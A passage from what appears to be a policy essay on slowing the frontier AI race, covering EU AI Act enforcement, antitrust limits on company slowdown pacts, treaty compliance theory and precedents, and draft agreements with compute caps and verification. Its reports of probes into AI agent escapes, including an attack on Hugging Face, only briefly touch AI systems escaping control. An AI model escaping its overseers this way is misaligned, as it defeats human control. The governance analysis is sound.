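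Exclusion from the market is therefore the more important sanction, provided companies believe the Commission would use it. In this example, a year's exclusion deters more than the fine if its probability is above 7.5 percent. But exclusion would also hurt European businesses that depend on the model, and a company that knows this may doubt the threat.

Companies have little evidence for estimating the odds of enforcement. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies to its information requests. Bloomberg added that proceedings could increase tension with the United States, whose president accuses the EU of using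 its technology laws to target American firms. A company deciding whether to risk non-compliance will consider that pressure as well as the text of the Act.

The same figures suggest why large companies rarely leave. Altman said in 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but quickly withdrew the threat. A company with $4 billion a year at stake will accept considerable costs to stay. A company that earns only $200 million a year in the EU might not, if it doubts that it can comply. The law calculates the fine from worldwide turnover, so with the same total sales and the same odds, this company would also have an expected fine of $300 million. That is more than it earns in the EU in a year, so it would do better to leave.

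### Developers outside the EU's reach

The EU cannot use market access to influence a company that does not want it. A Chinese developer can earn money at home and in countries with lighter rules. A developer that keeps its best model for its own research may have no product to withdraw from the EU market, and the Act does not cover military projects. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, these competitors can benefit from the caution of those who comply.

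Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold explain in *AI regulation* why digital products escape local rules so easily. A government can seize a car at the border, but not an online service supplied from abroad. Their example is Google Books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where copyright law allowed it, and then offered the service to Europeans. An AI developer could likewise train its model wherever the law is most lenient.

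The AI Act partly closes this gap by attaching duties to the sale of a model, wherever the company trained it. The EU could go further with a law that applied to any model whose effects reached Europe. Lancieri and colleagues point out that American and European competition laws already cover cartels formed abroad if they raise prices at home. A similar law for AI could cover escapes like the attack on Hugging Face more clearly than the AI Act does. But the EU would struggle to penalize a company with no European sales or assets, and several countries with such laws could impose conflicting duties on the same model.

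One forecast is that neither the EU nor the United States will impose its AI rules on the world, because other countries have too much at stake to let a foreign power dominate, and that rules will instead be fragmented, with occasional bursts of cooperation. The forecast is based on strategic interests and on earlier disputes over copyright, privacy and cloud computing. It is more convincing about China than about the leading American developers, nearly all of which sell in Europe. EU law could therefore set common rules for much of the competition between companies, even if it does little about competition between states.

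### How competition acts on regulators

Regulators can also compete with one another to attract companies. Lancieri and colleagues describe how Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, which gave it jobs and exports while other EU countries bore much of the harm. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched some of its incentives. A government that fears losing AI companies has a similar reason to soften its rules, and the companies have a reason to encourage it to do so.

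The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules in 2026 looks like an example. It was part of a package known as the Omnibus, which the Commission presented as simplification that would help European companies compete. According to IBTimes UK's *3 Years After ChatGPT, the World Still Can't Agree on AI Rules* (2026), the provisional deal of May 2026 also gave companies until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to the output of generative AI systems already on sale. But the delay had a practical reason too. The standards that companies need for high-risk systems were late. Christoph notes that even after special measures to speed them up, the standards bodies were aiming for late 2026, which was after the original August deadline for many of those systems.

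The EU did not postpone enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models, which matter most for the race among frontier developers. The Omnibus is therefore good evidence that competition can weaken a compliance framework, but weaker evidence that it has weakened the rules for those developers.

In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws in the United States warned that without it the country would lose the race to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri attributes such proposals to the belief that a country becomes safer by giving up oversight to stay ahead. He calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it rests on three mistaken assumptions.

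Abiri disputes the idea that a lead in AI lasts, reporting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. He also disagrees that regulation slows innovation, because he thinks clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment. Nor does he accept that the faster country is more secure. He argues that weaker oversight makes it easier for adversaries to obtain tools for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and eventually leads to systems that nobody can control.

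A supporter of racing could reasonably reply to the first point that a lead of a few months may be enough if AI speeds up the research that produces the next model, because the advantage could grow before rivals catch up. If rivals do catch up quickly, a lead is less valuable, but a temporary delay also does less harm. On the second point, much of the evidence comes from environmental regulation. One review that Abiri cites found that such regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. This is somewhat reassuring for regulators, but it does not show that rules for frontier AI would have similarly small effects.

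The third point matters most for the choice between national laws and treaties. Abiri may be right that all countries would be safer if all regulated, but a government also wants to know whether regulating alone would make it safer. It would be safer from some dangers. For example, strict security at American laboratories makes it harder for China to steal their models, whatever Chinese law requires. But domestic rules offer little protection against an uncontrollable system built abroad. Abiri's argument therefore supports national regulation of many near-term risks, but does little to weaken the case for international agreement on the gravest ones.

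### When companies agree to slow down

If regulators hold back, the companies could try to agree on a slower pace themselves, but competition law may stop them. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that four subscribers to AI services filed a lawsuit in California on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. The subscribers claim that the companies' leaders agreed to coordinate a slowdown, and that this made paid subscriptions less valuable. Public statements of support are weak evidence of a binding pact, but the suit shows how customers can challenge one.

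Lawyers in the United States disagree about how much antitrust risk the companies face. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat a slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, and that existing legal protection for joint research would cover only part of such an agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. But The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver merely to discuss safety, and several experts agreed that existing law allows room for such talks. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, since the combination could shield them from challengers. Fear of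 prosecution could still deter useful cooperation, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes legislation and clearer guidance to address this.

In the EU, the main obstacle is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (not Article 101 of the AI Act). It prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and lists agreements to limit or control technical development as one example. A pact to train less capable models for a year would closely fit that description.

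Two older cases suggest how the Commission might view an agreement among AI developers. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. In 1999 it allowed washing machine makers to agree to stop producing their least efficient models, because the benefits to buyers and the environment outweighed the loss of choice. To be treated like the washing machine makers, AI developers would have to show that their agreement reduced a real danger, that consumers shared the benefit, that milder measures would not be enough, and that substantial competition remained.

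Since 2004 companies have had to make this judgment themselves, because the EU no longer grants individual exemptions in advance. The only soft safe harbour the Commission has since written for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. The Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, but that guidance doesn't bind the courts. Companies that judge wrongly can be fined up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover. For the company with $40 billion in sales, the maximum is $4 billion, more than three times the maximum fine for neglecting its duties on systemic risk.

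Developers may breach competition law by exchanging information, even if they make no agreement on pace. European Law Blog's *Collective compliance at the expense of competitive uncertainty?* explains that competition law protects companies' uncertainty about what their rivals will do. In a stag hunt, however, competitors come to trust one another enough to slow down by reducing that uncertainty. The post discusses a case in which Portuguese banks exchanged information, some of which consumer law required them to disclose. The EU's highest court held that mandatory disclosure is lawful as long as the exchange has no effect on the market beyond that of compliance itself. Developers could therefore safely publish what the AI Act requires them to publish, but sending one another their training schedules would be much riskier. An independent evaluator who reports only whether each company has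 kept to a safety limit would reveal less, though using an intermediary does not make an unlawful exchange lawful.

Competition authorities may not see rivalry as the danger. Perlman (2026), in *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, reports that Europe's top antitrust enforcer also raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. The two positions are compatible if competition gives customers safer products to choose from and regulation deals with harm to everyone else. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) is more favourable to cooperation. It examines fourteen ways AI developers could work together and suggests changes where they might conflict with EU competition law.

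Legislation could avoid much of this difficulty. Article 101 does not cover conduct that the law requires and companies have no freedom to vary, so if the EU imposed a minimum testing period or a cap on training compute, developers could obey it without forming a cartel. The EU has shown little sign of planning such a law. Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor* reports that a Commission spokesman, asked in September about slowing AI down, said the EU wanted the newest models available in Europe, provided they met its safety standards. Neither such a law nor a private pact between American companies would bind Chinese developers that stay out of the European market. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, which called Amodei's proposal a club that had drafted its membership rules before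 announcing the guest list.

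## When binding international agreements have changed what states do

A treaty could bind Chinese developers too, but only if China joined it. No state has to join a treaty, and no higher authority makes members comply. States have still destroyed whole stockpiles of weapons and given up profitable chemicals under some treaties, while other treaties have changed very little.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

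When a government signs a treaty, it approves the text and must not act against the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join. The main obligations usually begin only after ratification, a formal act of consent that often requires a vote in parliament. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must agree. Many states sign treaties without ratifying them. The Arms Trade Treaty has 33 such signatories, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University. The governments that negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided a Senate vote by making a political agreement instead of a treaty.

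Most treaties also need a minimum number of ratifications before they enter into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 must be ratified by 44 named states. More than 170 states have ratified it, but the United States and China are among the named states that have not, so it is still not in force. An AI treaty that required ratification by both countries would protect each from being bound without the other, but would also let either one keep the treaty from taking effect.

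A state can sometimes join a treaty with a reservation, which excludes or changes one of its obligations, and it can usually leave. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

If a member breaks a treaty, the International Court of Justice can hear the case only if the states involved accept its jurisdiction. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions, but its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can each veto them. In most cases the other members must enforce the treaty themselves, for example by restricting trade or suspending their own obligations under it.

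### Why joining has to pay

The economist Scott Barrett, who studies what treaties can achieve under these conditions, calls a treaty self-enforcing if no state gains by staying out or by joining and then breaking it. Members must also be willing to carry out the punishments they threaten, because a threat is not credible if they would be better off forgiving the offender.

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, models a prisoner's dilemma with many countries. In one example with five countries, each country that cuts its pollution gives up 4 units of payoff, and each cut gives all five countries 3 units each.

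| Countries that cut | Result for each that cuts | Result for each that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 11 | – |

The five countries would do best together if they all cut, but a treaty among all five is unstable. A country that leaves gets 12 instead of 11, as long as the other four keep cutting. The four could threaten to stop, but that would take each of them from 8 to 0, so the threat isn't credible. A treaty between two countries is stable, because if either leaves, the other stops too, and both drop from 2 to 0. A third country has no reason to join, because it gets 6 outside and would get 5 inside.

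In another of Barrett's examples, 150 countries can all cooperate. Each cut costs the country making it 149 and is worth 1 to every country, so when everyone cuts, each country spends 149 to receive 150. If one country leaves, the other 149 gain nothing by continuing, so their threat to stop is credible. But each member gains only 1 from the treaty. Throughout the model, Barrett finds that nearly all countries will take part in full cooperation only when they gain little from it, and that the number willing to take part falls as the potential gain rises.

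Penalties for members who break the rules do not solve this problem, because a member can escape them by leaving. Barrett therefore considers free-riding, in which a country stays out and benefits from others' efforts, a greater obstacle than cheating. A threat strong enough to keep a country in the treaty is also strong enough to make it comply.

Barrett's model is encouraging for AI because it finds that any two countries can sustain full cooperation, and the United States and China lead the field. But the countries in his model see one another's choices, care almost as much about the distant future as about the present, and can always retaliate against a breach. If a state could gain a permanent lead in AI before its rival noticed, the rival's threat to resume racing would not deter it, because the rival would act too late. The theory also assumes a prisoner's dilemma, whereas a treaty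 needs much weaker enforcement in a stag hunt.

When a problem involves many participants, one option is to negotiate with fewer of them. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* argues that climate talks among the twenty or so largest emitters would achieve more than talks among all UN members, even if the smaller talks produced two or three competing treaties. Competing treaties would work less well for AI if their members formed rival blocs that raced to stay ahead of each other.

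### High compliance and shallow promises

In the 1990s, several legal scholars and political scientists argued that enforcement mattered little. They observed that states mostly kept their treaties, and that violations usually resulted from unclear wording, a lack of money or expertise, or unexpected social and economic changes. They recommended technical help and greater transparency over punishment.

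Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that states choose which treaties to make, so they may comply because they have promised little more than they would have done anyway. They compared this group of scholars to a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 percent. She concludes that rehearsals are useless because her district's orchestras make about as many mistakes as those in a rival district that kept its funding, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music.

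Downs and colleagues define the depth of cooperation as the difference between what a treaty requires and what states would have done without it. In their model of two countries with high tariffs, making a treaty deeper increases the temptation to cheat faster than it increases the benefits. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if the victim of a breach would retaliate for two periods. The deepest treaty the countries can sustain cuts tariffs by about 37 percent, and it holds only if the victim would retaliate forever.

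The 1979 SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union was shallow by this measure, since it let their nuclear arsenals grow 50 to 70 percent by 1985. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was much more ambitious, and its members broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers exceeded the limit by about 3,000 tons, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 percent larger than Japan had announced.

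Not all the evidence supports the argument of Downs and colleagues. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty without agreeing on any penalties. Downs and colleagues suspect that such cuts owed much to the Soviet Union's political transformation. But the two countries signed this treaty in 1987, four years before the Soviet state collapsed, and let inspectors watch them destroy the missiles. The United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, add that a treaty can change the behaviour even of states that already meant to comply when they joined.

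Trade fits the argument better. As trade rules became more demanding in the 1990s, governments made it easier to punish violations. Under the older system, the accused state could block a ruling. The World Trade Organization, founded in 1995, allowed retaliation unless every member objected. Even this system depended on its strongest members. The United States blocked the appointment of appeal judges, and the appeals body stopped working in December 2019.

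If an AI treaty only required developers to publish safety frameworks, compliance would probably be very high, because the leading American companies already publish them. That would be no evidence that states would keep a promise to stop training more capable models.

### What the statistics show

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest review of treaties' measured effects. The researchers found 224 quantitative studies among 24,096 records, according to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders. Co-author Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus, in an interview for *Do International Treaties Work?*, that 82 of the studies reported enough detail to combine statistically and that the analysis covered 53 treaties.

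Only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. The researchers found no significant effect in the intended direction for environmental, human rights, humanitarian, maritime or security treaties. Hoffman's research group examined four features of treaty design, and its summary, Global Strategy Lab's *Most existing international treaties do not work*, reports that only enforcement might improve results. Enforcement here means that a court, committee or other authority can impose a specific consequence. Treaties negotiated by about five countries or fewer also seemed to do better, roughly as Barrett's theory would suggest.

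These results cover only 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties that exist (*Lessons for COP30*, an article on environmental treaties, mistakenly gives the larger number as the size of the study). The effects of some treaties are also much harder to measure than those of others. For example, nobody can observe how many countries would have nuclear weapons without the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A study can also fail to find a significant effect because the data are too few or too varied to reveal one. An average for all security treaties is therefore poor evidence about a particular agreement with strong inspections.

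States that join a treaty differ from those that do not. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, but the treaty is unlikely to be the main cause. States may also accept enforcement mostly when they already intend to comply, so adding a penalty clause to an AI treaty might achieve less than the average effect suggests.

Trade treaties worked with or without formal enforcement. Barrett excludes them from his model because a country can withhold the benefits of trade from a partner that cheats. Countries can't do this with a safer climate or a lower risk of an AI catastrophe, so a treaty on either may need to include some other benefit that its members can deny to outsiders.

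### Ozone and climate

The Montreal Protocol bars its members from trading ozone-depleting chemicals, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, with non-members. A country outside the treaty therefore loses customers and suppliers, and factories gain little by moving there. Poorer countries got extra time to phase out the chemicals, and a fund paid for by richer members has covered their additional costs since the early 1990s. Nearly every state joined, and the world has phased out 98 percent of the chemicals, according to *Lessons for COP30*.

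The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 illustrates Barrett's point about free-riding. It limited greenhouse gas emissions for industrialised countries but did not restrict trade with countries that stayed out. The United States signed it but never ratified it. A member that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a penalty of 30 percent of the shortfall. Canada's emissions were far above its target when it announced in 2011 that it was leaving, and by leaving it avoided the penalty.

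PauseAI cites the Montreal Protocol as a precedent for halting frontier AI, but the protocol's economics were unusually favourable. Barrett argues that the benefits of banning ozone-depleting chemicals were so large relative to the cost that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country acted. Downs and colleagues note that most of the early cuts came before the protocol was ratified. The treaty probably contributed most by bringing in poorer countries and preventing production from moving to other countries.

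Some parts of this arrangement could work for AI. Frontier developers need advanced chips from a few suppliers, so members could refuse to sell chips to outsiders and share the benefits of AI with countries that joined. The threat is weaker against a state that can make its own chips, as China is trying to do. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes for the substances they gave up, while a developer that stops training more capable models has no equally profitable substitute. Many governments do not yet believe that the benefits of stopping would outweigh the losses.

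### Chemical and biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspection system. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto action against itself. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of workers. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the programme only in 1992.

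Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, declare their stockpiles and relevant factories, and inspectors from an international organisation in The Hague check the declarations and watch the destruction of the weapons. A member can also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another country, though apparently none ever has. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles.

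Inspections did not prevent every violation. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators later concluded that its air force had carried out further chemical attacks. In 2021, members suspended Syria's voting rights, a mild penalty for such a serious breach.

Inspections explain only part of the difference between the chemical and biological weapons conventions. Chemical arsenals contained thousands of tonnes of material, while a laboratory can grow a dangerous germ in equipment that also makes vaccines. Governments negotiated an inspection system for biological weapons, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial secrets without catching violators. States may agree to inspections mainly where they are likely to work. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) found no oversight for 40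 percent of the weapons regulated by 128 arms control treaties since 1817.

Large AI training runs are closer to chemical weapons production because they need big installations full of specialised equipment, while a finished model is closer to a germ because anyone who obtains its weights can copy them. A complete ban like those on chemical and biological weapons is unrealistic because AI has so many uses. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, an article on laws for suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA, calls treaties the strongest tool of governance because they put all providers under the same rules. However, the Soviet programme shows that equal rules achieve little if nobody checks compliance.

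### Nuclear safeguards

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five states to have nuclear weapons and obliges all other members not to acquire them. In return, the others may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the five must negotiate towards disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that members without weapons do not divert nuclear material to weapons. They compare records of what entered and left a plant with what is still there.

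This method can detect missing material only if the state has declared it. Iraq was a member of the treaty, and before 1991 inspectors visited its Tuwaitha nuclear centre and found the declared fuel in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working on uranium enrichment, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors had no routine right to enter. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also planned to make a bomb from the declared fuel between inspections. The Gulf War interrupted the work, and the Security Council then gave inspectors much wider powers in Iraq.

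In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must declare more of its nuclear activities and let inspectors visit more sites at short notice. Inspectors can also take environmental samples, which may reveal traces of undeclared material. About 140 states have the protocol in force, but it remains voluntary, so the states that inspectors most want to visit can refuse it.

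Nine states now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it. The treaty is only part of the reason so few states have these weapons, because military alliances and the difficulty of building a bomb also limited their spread.

An agreement that counts only declared data centres could repeat the failure in Iraq. Like nuclear material, advanced chips are scarce, physical and hard to make, and a treaty could make use of this. But the same chips work equally well for permitted and forbidden training, so inspectors would also need to find out what the chips were computing, and do so before a forbidden training run ended.

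### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence has a different purpose from these treaties. It requires members to ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess and reduce risks, provide remedies for people whose rights AI systems violate, and protect democratic institutions. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* also mentions transparency requirements, such as identifying AI-generated content.

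These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state can either apply the convention's main obligations or take "other appropriate measures" that serve the same purpose. Norway chose the main obligations, and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would apply the convention to companies through the AI Act, so its ratification added no significant duties for AI companies that already complied with the Act.

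Members do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it excludes national defence altogether. It also generally excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It therefore does not cover much of the competition between states, or between laboratories before they release a model. The convention does not limit computing power, capability or the speed of development.

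Members must report on what they have done, and they discuss the convention at regular conferences. But the convention has no international inspectors, and any penalties for breaches come from each state's own law. The Carnegie Endowment's description of the convention as legally enforceable therefore overstates its force.

The convention is also not yet in force. The Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three by Council of Europe member states, and then a waiting period of more than three months. Even if four more signatories had ratified it the next day, it could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

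States can add obligations to a framework convention later. Members of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention added a protocol on illegal trade in 2012, in force since 2018, according to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*. A protocol on frontier AI could likewise add limits and inspections to the Council of Europe's convention. It would bind only the states that accepted it, and China would first have to decide to take part.

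## What a binding AI safety agreement would have to contain

A protocol on frontier AI, or any other agreement to slow the race, would have to settle seven things: what it limits, which states must join before it takes effect, who decides whether someone has crossed a limit, what consequences outsiders and violators face, how the limits change, how members share the benefits of AI, and how a member leaves. Each deals with a different part of the coordination failure.

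Three proposals for a binding agreement differ widely in what they would require. Scher and colleagues have drafted a 15-article agreement that would halt training above a fixed amount of computing. Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that would let developers continue until AI safety institutes find that a model is too dangerous. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an organisation that would certify countries whose AI rules meet an international standard. Its members would restrict trade with countries that don't qualify.

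### What the agreement limits

Two labs that agree to be Careful need a definition of Fast that both can recognise, or each will interpret the agreement to suit itself. A limit provides that definition. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they propose limiting compute instead.

Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the estimated training compute for DeepSeek-R1. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and may use only training methods from an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train one further with more than 10^23 FLOP. The draft limits further training because between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP by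 mid-2025, and many have public weights that no agreement could recall.

The H100, Nvidia's widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or 3.5 × 10^19 per day. Reaching 10^24 FLOP therefore takes about 29,000 chip-days.

| Number of H100 chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
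| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours |

The draft also controls the chips because large clusters are so fast. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

Sixteen hidden chips would need about five years to reach the main cap. Scher and colleagues estimate two years, because they assume a less precise number format that lets each chip do about two and a half times as many operations. Either is slow for a secret project. But at the higher speed, the chips could exceed the limit on further training of existing models in about ten weeks. Scher and colleagues accept that the allowance may have to be lowered, for example to eight chips.

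The draft also restricts research, because a better training method lets a developer build a more capable model under the same cap. The restrictions cover new ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread training across many small sites, and designs for more efficient AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

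In the United States, such a ban might violate freedom of speech. A 1946 law restricts information about nuclear weapons even when a private person discovers it, and the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. A 1979 case about an article on the hydrogen bomb might have decided the question, but the government dropped it.

Scholefield and colleagues leave the compute threshold to the safety institutes, which would examine each model above it at intervals during training.

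The proposal is ambiguous about what triggers a pause. It first requires that the institutes be convinced a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but then requires a pause only if they determine that it does. If the institutes test a model for a month and still can't tell, the developer must stop under the first standard but may continue under the second. Inconclusive results could be common, since Scholefield and colleagues themselves call model evaluation an immature science.

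Trager and colleagues would set minimum standards for each country's rules. For example, a country might have to license companies that train models using more than 10^24 FLOP, and cloud providers would refuse to serve companies without a licence. The scheme covers only civilian AI because Trager and colleagues expect military arms control to be slower and harder.

Of the three designs, only the halt sets a fixed limit on what competitors race for. The conditional treaty slows them when the institutes order a pause, and certification does so only if its standards limit capability or pace.

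### Who must join first, and who decides

With a condition for entry into force, no state has to stop until its most important competitors have ratified too. Scher and colleagues' draft has no article on this, although it makes the United States and China the first members of its governing council. Scholefield and colleagues say only that both countries must take part for the treaty to be effective.

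Trager and colleagues think a small group of countries could start without waiting for everyone, because trade restrictions put pressure on outsiders from the first day. However, if the group included neither the United States nor China, its members would cut themselves off from most of the best AI models and might suffer more than the countries they excluded.

Scher and colleagues describe a gradual route to the full agreement, in which the United States and China would first exchange information about their most powerful systems and announce large training runs in advance. These early steps might achieve a good deal by themselves in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma each country would mainly use the information to judge how fast it had to develop AI to avoid falling behind.

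The agreement would also have to settle who judges whether members have kept the rules. If each member judges itself, its rivals have little assurance. In the halt, the Executive Council decides. It consists at first of the United States and China and acts only when both agree, so neither can use it against the other. But either can also block a finding that it has broken the rules, or an inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory. To compensate, the draft expects each country to monitor the other with its own intelligence services. That may be enough in a stag hunt, where a country needs to know what its rival is doing but doesn't need a formal verdict.

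The conditional treaty gives the decision to the institutes instead of companies that want to win. However, an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, because those tests require access to trade secrets and a security clearance. American and Chinese officials would then each judge their own country's models, and each side would have to accept the other's results. A government that wants its companies to stay ahead has a reason to make its institute lenient.

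Certification judges a whole country. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes existing bodies that work similarly, including the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, and the UN agencies for civil aviation and shipping. They monitor whether countries adopt good rules and, in some cases, whether countries enforce them. Under Trager and colleagues' plan, national regulators would deal with the companies, so foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to steal secrets. But a regulator with excellent rules might overlook violations by its country's leading lab, and outsiders might take a long time to notice.

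### What outsiders and violators face

A country outside the agreement can benefit from others' restraint, and a member can secretly break its promise. The halt treats both problems in much the same way, because its supporters think superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to nonmembers. If a member broke the rules, the council could demand more monitoring, require the member to give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

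If these measures fail, the draft permits "Protective Actions" against members and non-members. These include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A state may take them only as a last resort, must say publicly what would end them, and may not use them to take territory or change a government. The other members promise not to retaliate.

The measures are this severe because a state could exceed the cap quickly. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the cap in seven hours and 100 times the cap in about 29 days. Sanctions that took a year to hurt would not deter a state that expected a lasting advantage from exceeding it.

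But a threat of force creates its own dangers. A single state may act on its own evidence, and the council reviews the action afterwards. The council could not condemn the United States or China without that country's consent. The threat is also much more believable against a small state than against a nuclear power, but the halt has to restrain two nuclear powers above all.

The legality of such a strike is also doubtful. The UN Charter, which prevails over other treaties, recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers would dispute whether a training run could justify a strike, especially on a country that never joined the agreement. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but those attacks show that states are willing to strike, which doesn't establish that the law allows it.

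The conditional treaty leaves enforcement to its members and lists no penalty for a state that fails to order a pause. That omission would matter less in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma.

Certification relies on trade restrictions for enforcement. Suppose country A fails to regulate its AI companies and loses its certificate. The members then ban imports of goods that depend on A's AI and may stop selling chips to A. If country B continues to trade with A, B can lose its certificate too. This gives each member a selfish reason to carry out the punishment, which addresses Barrett's worry that states won't punish others when doing so hurts themselves.

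A trade ban works best against countries that depend on foreign markets. The United States and China each have a large market at home, and their customers would also suffer from a ban. If most manufacturers eventually use AI somewhere in their supply chains, a literal ban on goods made with AI would stop nearly all trade with A, so members would probably have to define those goods more narrowly.

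### How a limit ages

A fixed compute cap would allow more capable models each year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would, after two years, allow a model as capable as one that originally took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is close to the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk.

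The draft's cap reflects the models of August 2025. If the trend has continued, by December 2026 developers can stay under the cap and train a model that would have taken about four times as much compute in August 2025, enough to match a model like DeepSeek-R1. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2, so one invention brought roughly two years of average progress.

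The cap could be lowered as algorithms improve, but a lower cap is harder to enforce. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to about 1.1 × 10^23 after two years and 1.2 × 10^22 after four to rule out the same capability. Sixteen H100s could perform 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP in about three weeks, so inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually perhaps home computers. This is the main argument for restricting research too. If restrictions slowed the yearly improvement to a factor of 1.5, an unchanged cap would allow 2.25 times as much effective compute after two years, rather than 9 times.

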